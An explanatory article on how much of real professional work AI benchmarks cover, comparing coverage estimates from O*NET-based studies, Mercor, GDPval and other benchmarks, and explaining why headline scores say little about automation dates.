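# How much professional work AI benchmarks capture, and what that means for forecasting automation

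## What does it mean for a benchmark to capture professional work?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, graded in a fixed way, that researchers use to compare models. Developers publish benchmark results when they release a model, and economists and forecasters use those results to estimate how much human work AI could take over, and how soon. Most of the tasks are narrow. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives fixing bugs, solving maths problems and writing reports as typical examples. It lists as an open question whether AI can go from such tasks to messier, open-ended jobs. The answer depends partly on how much of a job the tasks contain.

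A score is the number that grading produces. On a multiple-choice test, it is accuracy, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Longer work needs a judge. Graders may count how many criteria on a list an output meets, which gives a rubric score. Or experts may compare the AI's output with a human professional's, which gives a win-or-tie rate, or how often they rate the AI's output at least as good.

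An exam question and an ordinary assignment from the same profession can look very different. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including professional accounting. In one question, the employer of a wage earner named Krete withheld $16,000 in federal tax over the year. She paid another $300 when she asked for more time to file, and her tax for the year came to $16,500. What amount is subject to the penalty for underpaying estimated tax: $0, $500, $1,650 or $16,500? Anyone who knows that US law imposes no such penalty when withholding covers at least 90% of the year's tax can work out in about a minute that the answer is $0, since Krete's withholding covered 97%.

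At year end, an accountant at a small law firm might be asked to propose accounting entries for court costs. The firm pays these costs up front for clients whose cases it takes on contingency, and recovers the money only if they win. The accountant has to go through the list of cases, the ledger of costs advanced and the register of entries already in the books, decide which cases need a new entry, and propose exactly those entries. The ledger and the case list may disagree, and the partner who knows why may be in court until Thursday. A colleague has to be able to post the proposed entries, and an auditor has to be able to follow them a year later.

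### The list of work

Measuring what share of work a benchmark covers requires a list of that work. Most researchers use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. An occupation is a kind of job, such as "accountants and auditors", and a task is a duty that people in that job perform. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), a comparison of human and AI workflows, reports that the database contains 923 occupations and 18,796 task requirements.

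O*NET OnLine's entry for *Accountants and Auditors* illustrates the level of detail, listing 29 tasks. Some are close to clerical, such as "Process invoices for payment". Others involve a lot of talking to people, such as conferring with company officials, interviewing workers to check that they record transactions properly, and advising clients on tax and estate plans.

The database groups the same tasks in two ways, by occupation and by work activity. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) describes the first grouping as a tree that runs from 23 job families, such as business and financial operations, down to occupations and then to tasks. The second grouping cuts across occupations. According to the database's *Data Dictionary* (2026), tasks link to detailed work activities, which link to intermediate activities, which in turn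 link to 41 general ones. For example, "Calculate tax information" is a detailed activity, while "Processing Information" is a general one that nurses and warehouse managers also do.

No level of this scheme is obviously right for describing benchmarks. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) judged the detailed and intermediate activities too fine to label consistently, and found that the general ones divided work in ways that didn't suit their purpose. They instead grouped the task statements into 18 activities of their own, including analysis, inspection, record-keeping and advising. Another team with a different purpose could reasonably have chosen a different list, and would then report different coverage.

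### Coverage, representativeness and quality

Discussions of benchmark results often conflate three questions: whether any test exists for a given kind of work, whether the test resembles the work, and whether a good score means that the model would do the work well.

Coverage is the share of items on a list of work that have at least one benchmark task. Wang and colleagues computed it by having a language model match each benchmark task to branches of the tree, then dividing the number of branches with at least one match by the total number of branches. A branch with one matching task therefore counts as much as a branch with ten thousand.

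A benchmark can also match an activity very loosely. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigns public benchmarks to the general work activities. It assigns two to "Developing Objectives and Strategies", one of which is the bar exam for lawyers, and 21 to "Assisting and Caring for Others", including a machine-translation contest and the multiple-choice exam with the question about Krete. Both activities are covered under the definition above, although an employer probably wouldn't hire a carer based on results from such benchmarks.

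Representativeness is how closely a benchmark task matches the scope, context and difficulty of the real work it stands for. The Krete question belongs to tax work, but it leaves out getting the documents from the client, noticing that one is missing, and deciding which rule applies when nobody has named the penalty. Tests that look much more like work can also be unrepresentative. *AI Agents for Human Work*, the project page for the study by Wang and colleagues, notes that some tasks superficially resemble real work but require little knowledge of the field or only a narrow set of skills.

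Even on a realistic task, whether a high score means good work depends on what the grading checks. Hua and colleagues examined a task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, in which the model has to write a script that uploads a file of user records to cloud storage. Six automated tests check that the script runs and leaves a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals. The researchers wrote one script that uploaded only the first row and another that scrambled every email address. Both passed all six tests, though an employer would consider either a failure, quite possibly a serious one. The researchers then read the test code for all 25 public tasks of this type and found that in 13 of them, an output could alter the source data and still pass.

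### Tasks, hours or pay

The share of a job that the tests cover also depends on whether we count tasks or hours. Suppose an accountant's 40-hour week consists of five tasks, and tests exist for two of them.

| Task | Hours a week | Does a test exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing tax returns | 4 | Yes |
| Preparing adjusting journal entries | 6 | Yes |
| Reconciling accounts | 10 | No |
| Examining records and interviewing staff | 12 | No |
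| Advising clients | 8 | No |

Coverage is 40% by tasks (two of five) and 25% by hours (10 of 40). If the list consists of occupations, accountancy counts as covered.

Within a single salaried job, weighting by pay gives the same answer as weighting by hours. Across several occupations, the answers can differ because pay differs. Suppose the accountant earns $40 an hour and a clerk earns $20, each works 40 hours, and tests cover 28 of the clerk's hours. With the accountant's 10 tested hours, the tests cover 38 of 80 hours, or 47.5%. By pay they cover $960 of $2,400, or 40%, because more of the untested time belongs to the better-paid person. Hours seem the better weight for estimating how much of people's working time could be affected, and pay for estimating economic value.

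Real benchmarks show the same spread. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional assignments, reported that one set of 220 tasks covered 71.4% of the skills in the database, 63.4% of its general work activities and 14.15% of its tasks. The 14.15% comes from dividing 208 matched tasks by 1,470, presumably the number belonging to the 44 occupations in the benchmark. Dividing by all 18,796 task statements instead would give about 1%.

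The number of tasks listed for an occupation depends partly on O*NET's rules for including them. According to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, release 29.0 raised the minimum relevance rating for keeping a task on an occupation's list from 10% to 25%. The change affected 466 task statements in 228 occupations, in addition to 80 occupations whose ratings were already due for an update. The share of tasks that benchmarks cover can therefore change even when the benchmarks and the work stay the same.

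Measuring work in hours would avoid this problem, but O*NET does not record how long tasks take. Its *Task Ratings* cover only the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks in 911 occupations, so researchers use substitutes. To weight the tasks within an occupation, Patwardhan and colleagues put the three ratings on a common scale and averaged them. Wang and colleagues weighted occupations by employment and median pay. The average rating is a rough stand-in for time, because a task such as checking the cash balance may be important, relevant and daily but take only five minutes.

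### The captured share

Coverage and representativeness combine into one quantity, the captured share: the part of real work that is both covered and represented faithfully, weighted by hours or pay. For a list of tasks numbered i,

captured share = Σ (wᵢ × cᵢ × rᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of the task in hours or pay, cᵢ is 1 if a test exists and 0 if not, and rᵢ is the representativeness of the test on a scale from 0 to 1.

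We can treat r as the fraction of a task's hours that the test reproduces. If the tests for the accountant's tax returns and journal entries supply all the documents and facts, and finding these takes half the time in practice, then r is 0.5 for both tasks. The captured share is (4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.5) ÷ 40, or 12.5%. Tests exist for two tasks in five, but they reproduce only five hours of a 40-hour week. Of the other 35 hours, 30 belong to tasks with no test, and five are spent finding the documents and facts that the tests supply.

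The weak point of the formula is r. Researchers can count tests and estimate hours with a survey, but they have no standard way to measure how faithful a test is, and difficulty in particular does not reduce to hours. The accountant's captured share would be 5% with r at 0.2 and 22.5% with r at 0.9. The formula also treats tasks as separable, which they often are not. An accountant who reconciles a client's accounts learns what to raise at the next meeting, and may miss those issues if they only receive the finished reconciliation.

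The formula doesn't include scores, so the captured share is 12.5% whether a model gets full marks on both tests or fails them. The share measures how much of the job the scores are evidence about, not how good the model is.

### From a score to a date

Suppose a model scores 90% on an accounting benchmark, and a forecaster concludes that AI will do most of accountants' work by a certain year. Following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, Hua and colleagues treat a conclusion like this as resting on a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. For automation, the chain runs roughly as follows.

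1. From the score to the tested task. The forecaster infers that the model can prepare journal entries in an office and not only in the test, which requires a realistic task and grading that checks what an employer cares about.
2. From the tested task to untested ones. A model that prepares journal entries well is supposed to be able to reconcile accounts too, or to learn to soon. This requires that skill carries over between tasks.
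3. From separate tasks to the whole job. Someone has to decide what needs doing, notice when one task upsets another, and answer for the result.
4. From the job to economic or scientific output. If AI does part of the work faster, total output rises only as far as the remaining part allows. Epoch AI makes this point about research, where physical testing could hold back progress however many ideas AI comes up with.
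5. From output to a date. The forecaster extends a trend in scores into the future and picks the level at which AI counts as good enough. Time for firms to adopt the technology comes on top, and Patwardhan and colleagues point out that with electricity and computers this often took years or decades.

If a forecaster doesn't know what share of a job the tests capture, each of these inferences after the first is weaker. A model that does the accountant's five captured hours perfectly could save anywhere from five hours a week, if it can do none of the other work, to 40, if it can do all of it. If the tests captured 80% of the job, the same success would save between 32 and 40 hours, and performance on untested work would hardly matter. Without knowing the captured share, the forecaster can't tell how wide the range is, so the estimate for the whole job has no definite margin of error, and neither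 does the estimate of output based on it. The forecast date is affected most, because a trend in scores can at best indicate when AI will be able to do all the tested tasks, and by then it might be able to do nearly all of an accountant's job or only an eighth of it. Strong evidence that skill carries over to untested work would remove much of this uncertainty, since a small sample of tasks would then be enough. Epoch AI reports that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, but leaves open whether this reflects a general ability or separate work by AI companies on each area. If it reflects separate work, it gives little reason to expect progress on tasks that nobody tests.

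## What share of the work people do is tested by any benchmark?

Published estimates range from about 5% to 85%. The low estimates count individual tasks or working hours, while the high ones count broad categories of work, such as "Getting Information", and treat a category as covered if any benchmark tests part of it. None of these estimates measures how closely the tests resemble the work.

### Job families and work activities

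Wang and colleagues collected 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. An agent benchmark places the model in an environment such as a web browser or a desktop, where it acts, observes the result and acts again. The researchers included only benchmarks in which at least some tasks correspond to real work. They excluded single-step tests such as multiple-choice exams, but note that these already cover simple subtasks in many fields that agent benchmarks neglect.

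Many large benchmarks repeat similar tasks, so the researchers sampled 10,288 tasks, adding them in batches of five until new batches contributed little coverage. They then used GPT-5 to match each task to every category that applied. Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the job tree and 85.4% of the 41 general work activities.

The reported percentages appear to come from a much coarser count than the formula describes, which includes branches down to the most detailed level. The 43 benchmarks take only 11 different values for job coverage, from 4.3% to 47.8%, all multiples of 1/23. The total of 56.5% is 13/23, and there are 23 job families. A count of the tree's 743 occupations or 5,806 tasks would be very unlikely to produce that pattern by chance. For activities, the total of 85.4% is 35/41, and 40 of the 43 individual figures are multiples of 1/41. The other three are multiples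 of 1/9, and there are nine groups one level above those 41.

So one matching example seems to have been enough to count a whole job family as covered. This explains why nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of remote work, cover five of the 23 families, while the 12,251 tasks in WebShop, a benchmark of online shopping, cover only two. Fifty everyday activities for simulated robots cover nine.

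Most of the examples belong to the computer and mathematical job family, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management received 1.4% of the examples, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and law 0.3%, although the researchers classified 70% to 88% of the work in these three fields as digital. The mismatch is just as large by pay. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary of the study, reports that US employers pay managers a total of $1,326.3 billion a year, compared with $563.6 billion for computer and mathematical staff. The summary also describes the 56.5% as a share of "work activities", which suggests a much finer measure than the actual one, 13 of 23 job families.

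The benchmark examples cluster in two of the 41 activities, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers". Wang and colleagues weighted jobs by each activity's importance in them and estimated that these two account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, or 5.5% together, though the paper elsewhere puts the total below 5%. Very few examples cover activities that involve dealing with other people, which are part of most jobs.

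One example can also count towards several activities. About a third of the examples (32.6%) involve four or more, and 27.0% involve only one. A single example that involves four activities can add almost ten percentage points to activity coverage. Most examples (77.1%) also match more than one job family, but only 8.5% match more than three.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, by Blair Hudson of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, uses the same 41 activities. Hudson started from 452 public benchmarks, ten times as many as Wang and colleagues, but found benchmarks for only 24 activities (58.5%) and none for physical or managerial ones. Hudson assigned each benchmark as a whole, according to what it primarily measures, whereas Wang and colleagues matched individual examples to every relevant activity. Wang and colleagues also included two benchmarks of physical tasks,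 and they point out that many activities apply to both digital and physical work, so a digital test can cover an activity that some workers do by hand. The difference between their 35 activities and Hudson's 24 therefore seems to come mostly from the matching rules rather than the supply of tests.

Full coverage is even easier to reach with a shorter, more general list. O*NET also lists 35 skills, such as reading comprehension and negotiation, and *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) covered all 35 with 263 tasks written for the purpose. We can learn almost nothing from that 100% coverage about what share of anyone's working week resembles those tasks.

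### Occupations, tasks and hours

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October 2026, uses a much finer list. Mercor sells evaluation and training data, and its *Off-the-shelf data* advertises ready-made sets of expert-written tasks that AI developers can license. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced that the company had raised $750 million, partly to expand its evaluation business. Mercor would benefit if its customers believed that most of the economy lacks tests, so its choices of method deserve some scrutiny.

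Mercor selected 29 benchmarks in which a model carries out work instead of answering questions about it. Each had to have at least 25 public tasks, resemble work that businesses need, and still be difficult for the best models. Mercor exempted its own APEX benchmarks from the public-task requirement because it has access to their hidden tasks. It also capped the number of benchmarks per job family, since software engineering and research would otherwise have dominated.

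A language model then tagged each test item, or prompt, with any number of matching O*NET tasks. Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it, and an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks was. By these rules, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks (4.9%) and 208 of 923 occupations (22.5%). Covered occupations average between four and five covered tasks, while O*NET lists about 20 tasks for a typical occupation.

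Coverage varies widely between job families. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 computer and mathematical occupations and 33 of 48 in business and finance, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education. Six of the 22 families on the map have no covered occupations. Mercor also found that, among tasks language models could plausibly speed up, those in occupations with a large total wage bill are more likely to have tests. For example, lawyers' tasks have many tests, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks have hardly any.

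Mercor found that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. It took its estimates of those hours from Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, multiplies the number of times a worker does a task per day by how long it takes each time. The frequencies come from worker surveys in O*NET. To estimate the durations, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 which task takes longer in every pair of tasks within an occupation, and used the answers to rank the tasks. They then solved for durations that respected the ranking and filled a seven-hour day.

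The share of an occupation's work that AI could help with can change greatly when tasks are weighted by the time they take. AI could help with 44% of massage therapists' tasks, such as keeping treatment records, but these take up only an estimated 16% of their working time. For actuaries, it could help with 37% of tasks, which take up an estimated 89% of working time because actuaries spend most of their day on a few long analytical tasks.

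These estimates are rough. In 64% of occupations, no solution satisfied the whole ranking, so the researchers had to drop part of it. They also asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations to rank their own tasks by duration, and compared the combined rankings with the researchers' estimates. The rank correlation was between 0.50 and 0.66, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Individual workers agreed with their own group about as well. But this checks only the order of durations, not the number of hours, and workers in the same occupation may divide their time quite differently. Mercor's conclusion doesn't require very precise estimates, because 80% of hours would still have little or no coverage if the covered tasks took twice as long as estimated.

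The selection of benchmarks matters more. Mercor acknowledges that any incomplete list understates coverage, that it cannot say by how much, and that its results are provisional. The cap lowers coverage especially in software engineering. Leaving out benchmarks that the best models have already mastered removes some of the tasks AI does best, which is strange if the aim is to learn what AI can do. Each choice has a reasonable justification, but they all lower measured coverage, which suits Mercor's business. The 90% is best read as a measure of coverage by 29 demanding agent benchmarks, not by all existing tests.

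### What a text-only exam can test

Another way to measure the gap is to count the tasks that a new benchmark could cover. *Self-building benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) tried this for exams that a language model writes and grades automatically. It considered only core tasks, meaning those critical to an occupation, and examined 2,058 of them from 123 occupations in business and finance, computing and mathematics, and management.

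For each one, they asked the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet four things:

1. What materials are absolutely necessary to do the task? The options included text, data, images, audio, video and virtual laboratories.
2. What tools are absolutely necessary, such as spreadsheet software, a web browser or video calls?
3. Can a person do the task remotely?
4. Is it feasible to write a practical exam that someone could take remotely?

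The researchers matched the human tools on these lists to tools that developers often build into language models. They then kept only the tasks for which a model could take a credible exam by reading and writing text, without tools. That left 149 tasks, or 7%. The share ranged from roughly 3% to 10% across the three groups of occupations.

One exam in the paper tests whether a model can compute the tax a client owes and complete the forms, as a tax preparer would. An exam writer can supply the client's figures and the tax tables as text. The filter would presumably exclude interviewing a client's staff, because that requires a live conversation. Reconciling accounts would be excluded if Claude classified it as needing a spreadsheet program, even though a model might be able to do it with the figures supplied as text.

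After the filter, Claude still had to write each exam's instructions, materials, answer key and grading program. The researchers rejected an exam if its own answer key repeatedly failed to get full marks.

The 7% and Mercor's 4.9% measure different things. Mercor counted tasks that existing benchmarks already test, while del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler counted tasks that one cheap, text-only type of exam could test. The 7% is not an upper limit on what benchmarks can cover, because most of the benchmarks in both Mercor's and Wang and colleagues' collections give the model tools and so can include tasks that the text-only filter rules out. But it suggests that even in office occupations, most tasks need more than a written question and a written answer.

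### Why 85% and under 10% can both be right

Suppose a researcher writes one good test of preparing adjusting journal entries, a task that O*NET lists for accountants. In a count of job families, this test covers business and financial operations, which adds 4.3 percentage points. Under Mercor's rules, it adds nothing until four more prompts match the same task, and the five together then add one task in 18,797, or about 0.005 percentage points. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the share of job families with at least one test, while the second measures the share of tasks with at least five matching prompts.

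| Source | Share covered | What the source counts | What it takes to count | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 85.4% | 41 work activities, equally weighted | One matching example | On the list; digital tests can also match |
| *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* | 58.5% | 41 work activities, equally weighted | One assigned benchmark | On the list, with no benchmarks |
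| Wang and colleagues | 56.5% | 23 job families, equally weighted | One matching example | On the list, with two benchmarks |
| Mercor | 22.5% | 923 occupations, equally weighted | One task with five prompts | On the list |
| Mercor | About 10% | Working hours, estimated | Five prompts per task | On the list |
| del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler | 7% | 2,058 core tasks in office occupations, equally weighted | A feasible text-only exam | Mostly outside the chosen occupations |
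| Mercor | 4.9% | 18,797 tasks, equally weighted | Five prompts per task | On the list |

The size of the categories accounts for most of the spread. For example, the 220 tasks in OpenAI's GDPval cover 14.15% of the tasks in its chosen occupations, but 47.8% of job families and 58.5% of work activities by Wang and colleagues' count.

Having more test questions doesn't necessarily mean covering more of an occupation's work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) matched business questions to O*NET occupations and counted how many of each occupation's intermediate work activities the questions involved. The 114 questions for economists involved only two of ten relevant activities. A map of occupations would still show economists as covered, even with Mercor's threshold of five prompts, as long as five of the questions matched the same task.

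Counting physical tasks in the total lowers coverage, because most tasks in farming or construction have no agent benchmark. Researchers interested only in computer work will want to remove these tasks, but there is no agreed way to do so. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) used GPT-4o to select tasks that people can do on a computer, within occupations that mainly involve computers, and also dropped tasks that workers rarely do, which left 2,131. Wang and colleagues counted 5,806 tasks that involve computer use. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) exempted 427 occupations from its GPT-4o filter, which had wrongly excluded occupations such as nursing and teaching, and ended up with 10,131 tasks.

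Mercor's 924 covered tasks make up 4.9% of the full list. If all of them also appeared on the shorter lists, they would make up 9% of the list of 10,131 tasks, 16% of the list of 5,806, and 43% of the list of 2,131. The true shares are probably lower, since some covered tasks are likely to be missing from the shortest list. Still, the choice of filter alone could change the measured share by a factor of several.

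The highest task-based estimate relies on a short list of tasks and generous matching. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* started from the same 2,131 tasks, grouped the occupations by shared skills, and designed a small set of tasks to represent each skill. It estimated that this set represents 71.9% of the daily tasks in 287 computer-using occupations. This assumes that one writing task, for example, can stand for the writing people do in many different jobs. That assumption may be good enough for comparing how humans and AI work, which was the study's aim, but the estimate is weak evidence that 71.9% of computer work has been tested.

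### Errors in the matching

Almost all of these figures depend on a language model's judgement to match tests to kinds of work. Wang and colleagues checked their model's judgements twice. In a sample of 90 examples, two human annotators and the model agreed on 90.9% of the job categories and 89.3% of the activities. In the other check, three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with the model on 92% and 93%. Most disagreements came from vague task descriptions. For instance, building a music recommendation system could belong to media or to computing.

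In both checks, people graded categories that the model had already chosen. They might have agreed less often if they had picked the categories themselves from the full list.

Even with 90% agreement, coverage figures are fragile, because one false match is enough to make an empty category count as covered. Suppose the model wrongly assigns one example in a thousand to a category that has no real tests. With 10,288 examples, that category would receive about ten false matches, enough to count as covered even if the rule required five matches instead of one. The share of examples in each field is much less sensitive to such errors, since ten stray examples would barely change the finding that computing dominates and law hardly appears.

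Mercor's matching task is harder because its model has to choose among 18,797 tasks rather than a few dozen categories. Requiring at least five matching tests before counting a task protects against isolated mistakes, but it also excludes tasks that have only one to four genuine tests. Mercor compared the model's tags with those of human experts only for its own APEX benchmarks, so the accuracy on other benchmarks is less certain.

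OpenAI and Wang and colleagues used different methods to map GDPval to work activities, so comparing their results provides a small independent check. OpenAI found that GDPval covers 63.4% of activities (26 of 41), and Wang and colleagues found 58.5% (24 of 41). The similar totals are mildly reassuring, although they don't prove that both teams picked the same activities.

### Gaps in the list of work

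Even a benchmark that matched O*NET perfectly would be limited by how accurately O*NET describes the job. *Extracting ONET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) points out that O*NET relies on surveys, changes slowly, and was not designed to track work over time. It cites a National Academy of Sciences report that found that the measurement of tasks "needs substantial work".

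Stanford researchers tested the lists directly by interviewing 132 workers in six occupations. Their project, TaskNet, identified 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET (Nordqvist, 2026, *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*). That is about 13 per occupation, compared with the 20 or so that O*NET lists on average, though some of the new tasks may be narrower than O*NET's. TaskNet matched only 75% of the tasks that O*NET lists for these occupations and 72.5% of the activities in employers' job postings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database*). The unmatched quarter of O*NET's tasks could be ones that workers no longer do, ones they do too rarely to mention, or ones the interviews missed.

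If benchmark writers start from O*NET, as several have, they are unlikely to test tasks it omits, so every coverage figure based on O*NET is somewhat too high. The estimates of hours have the same problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set aside one hour of an eight-hour day for breaks, commuting and unlisted tasks combined, and spread the other seven over the tasks O*NET lists. If an accountant spends two hours a day on something O*NET omits, this method would count most of that time as spent on listed tasks.

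The wording of a task can also leave out what it requires. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) notes that a task that sounds suitable for AI may in practice depend on physical access, live interaction, exact execution or responsibility for serious consequences. A language model that matches tests to one-line task statements has no information about these requirements. For some new occupations, the task lists may also be too coarse to be very useful, and *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a separate list for AI research.

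### Choosing a figure

Wang and colleagues' comparisons of test examples with employment and pay are the most useful numbers for deciding where to build new benchmarks. They show that management and law have few tests relative to their size, and they are not affected much by matching errors. The headline figures of 56.5% and 85.4% are much less useful for this purpose because they show only the share of fields with any test.

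A bank comparing models for a particular department will find Hudson's mapping more useful, because it groups existing scores by activity and then by area of banking. The 7% from del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler is useful for judging how much work cheap, automatically generated exams can test without tools.

Forecasts of automation need a share of working time. Mercor's 10% is the closest available figure, but it needs three corrections. Counting benchmarks outside Mercor's 29 would raise it by an unknown amount. Restricting it to professional work would also raise it, since the total includes the hours of drivers, cooks and builders. If professional work made up half of all hours, for example, and all the tested hours fell within it, coverage would double to 20%. Adjusting for tests that reproduce only part of a task would lower it. If tests reproduced half of each task on average, the share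 in this example would fall back to 10%.

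## How do benchmark tasks differ from the jobs they are drawn from?

It is easiest to judge how much of a real task a benchmark reproduces when the benchmark was built to resemble paid work. The latest available top scores on five such benchmarks (GDPval, the Remote Labor Index, APEX-Agents, Agents' Last Exam and GDPx) range from 4% to about 80%. Much of that spread seems to come from how the developers chose, packaged and graded the tasks, so a score means little to someone who doesn't know those choices.

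### Who wrote the tasks and what they left out

To build GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked the mainly digital occupations in them with the largest total wages, 44 in all. Professionals in those occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. An AI model flagged tasks that seemed too simple, such as those that would take five minutes. GDPval also leaves out physical work and anything that requires extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. The 44 occupations include registered nurses, and these exclusions remove nearly everything nurses do at a bedside.

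The average task takes seven hours according to the paper's main text, or 8.6 in its table for the full set. Half the tasks take four hours or less, but a few very long ones, including one of 605 hours, raise the average. The model gets a written brief and, in about two thirds of cases, reference files. Experts from the same occupation then compare its output with a human professional's, with neither labeled. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average, and two graders agree about 71% of the time.

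The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the hiring platform Upwork, at an average price of $600. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the benchmark, along with GDPval and APEX-Agents, for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us*. The most important filter they found is that graders must be able to judge the output by eye or ear, so the benchmark consists largely of work such as product animations, interior renderings and musical arrangements. Freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project but received an average of only $41 for supplying it to the benchmark. Brand and Burnham wonder what nuances may have been lost because this pay was so low.

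APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, the data company behind the map of benchmark coverage. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers invented its 480 tasks, which take an expert about two hours each. The model has no web access and must find what it needs in a file system full of irrelevant material. In one task it must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under EU law, and the files include another client's documents and non-EU privacy laws. In about 90% of tasks the output is a text answer, which a language model checks against a rubric.

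Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark introduced in June 2026 (Sun, Han et al.), currently has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of digital work. More than 250 experts contributed, many by uploading past projects that had taken them days or weeks. The model works on a virtual computer with the relevant software installed, and a program usually grades the files the model produces.

To make that grading possible, Sun and colleagues accept only tasks with a checkable result. They don't want "Design an RPG game with monsters," for example. They prefer a task like reproducing an existing game in a particular program, because software can compare the copy with the original. Copying a game may take just as much technical skill as designing one, but it leaves out most of a game designer's decisions, such as what would be fun to play.

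SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, took a different approach in its November 2026 benchmark, *GDPx*. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that choosing tasks by share of GDP is a mistake, because AI revenue will come mostly from fields where the best models earn back their high price. The benchmark's 206 tasks, made by 14 specialised data companies, cover 11 fields, including chip design, quantitative trading, law and AI research, but leave out government, real estate and insurance. Choosing fields this way may be sensible for tracking the best models, but it makes GDPx a poor sample of what most professionals do.

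| Benchmark | Who wrote the tasks | What the developers filtered out | Average human time | What the model gets | Grading | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | Physical work, conversation, private data, very simple tasks | 7 hours | Full brief, any files needed, web access | Experts compare output with a human's | 79.9%, metric unclear (August 2026) |
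| Remote Labor Index | Upwork freelancers, from past projects | Output that graders can't judge by eye or ear | 29 hours | Client's brief, necessary files, web access | People compare output with the freelancer's | 4% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | Easier versions of tasks | 2 hours | Brief, many irrelevant files, no web access | Language model applies a rubric | 30% (February 2026) |
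| Agents' Last Exam | Over 250 experts, largely from past projects | Physical industries, single actions, uncheckable output | Days or weeks for the original projects | Brief, input files, computer with software | Mostly programs, using reference output | 59.3% mean score (September 2026) |
| GDPx | 14 data companies | Fields with less use for the best models; apparently also easy tasks | – | – | All-or-nothing in finance and law | 19.3% (November 2026) |

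The latest GDPval score is hard to compare with earlier ones because its metric is unclear. Epoch AI notes that GDPval results are reported both as a win rate and as a rate of wins plus ties. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had a win-or-tie rate of 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). By August, the highest score on Mercor's GDPval leaderboard was 79.9% on the 220 public tasks, but the headline doesn't identify the model or the metric. Progress since February could therefore be about six percentage points if the new score includes ties, or about 20 if it counts only wins.

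The table's Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents scores are for Claude Opus 4.6, which several newer generations of models have since replaced. Scores can change a great deal in much less time. GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6% on the launch leaderboard of SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*. Less than four weeks later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported 19.3% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The table's February scores are still useful for comparing benchmarks with one another, since they come from the same month, but not for judging what AI can do now.

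### Two kinds of score on Agents' Last Exam

Snorkel AI, a data company that worked on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, reports in a post titled *Agents' Last Exam* that the best agent passed 26% of tasks at launch. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement had reported a score of 59.3%. Better models explain part of the increase, but the two numbers also measure different things.

The grading program gives each output a score between 0 and 1. The mean score averages these, so a half-finished spreadsheet can earn partial credit. The full-pass rate is the share of tasks on which the model gets full credit. Suppose a task has ten checks of equal weight and a model has a 90% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Its mean score will be 90%, but it will pass all ten checks only about 35% of the time.

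Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had a mean score of 53.6 out of 100 and a full-pass rate of 30.6%. OpenAI's table doesn't name its metric, but it also lists 53.6% for Sol, so the 59.3% for Astra is almost certainly a mean score too.

| Model | Full-pass rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 24.0% | About 42% |
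| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 22.0% | About 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 30.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 59.3% |

The approximate means are averages of Sun and colleagues' results for the three difficulty levels, weighted by the number of tasks. A few tasks belong to two levels, so the true means could be a few points higher or lower. If Astra's full-pass rate were related to its mean score in the same way as Sol's, it would be about 34%. The like-for-like gain in the three months from June to September was probably much smaller than the more than twofold increase from 26% to 59.3%.

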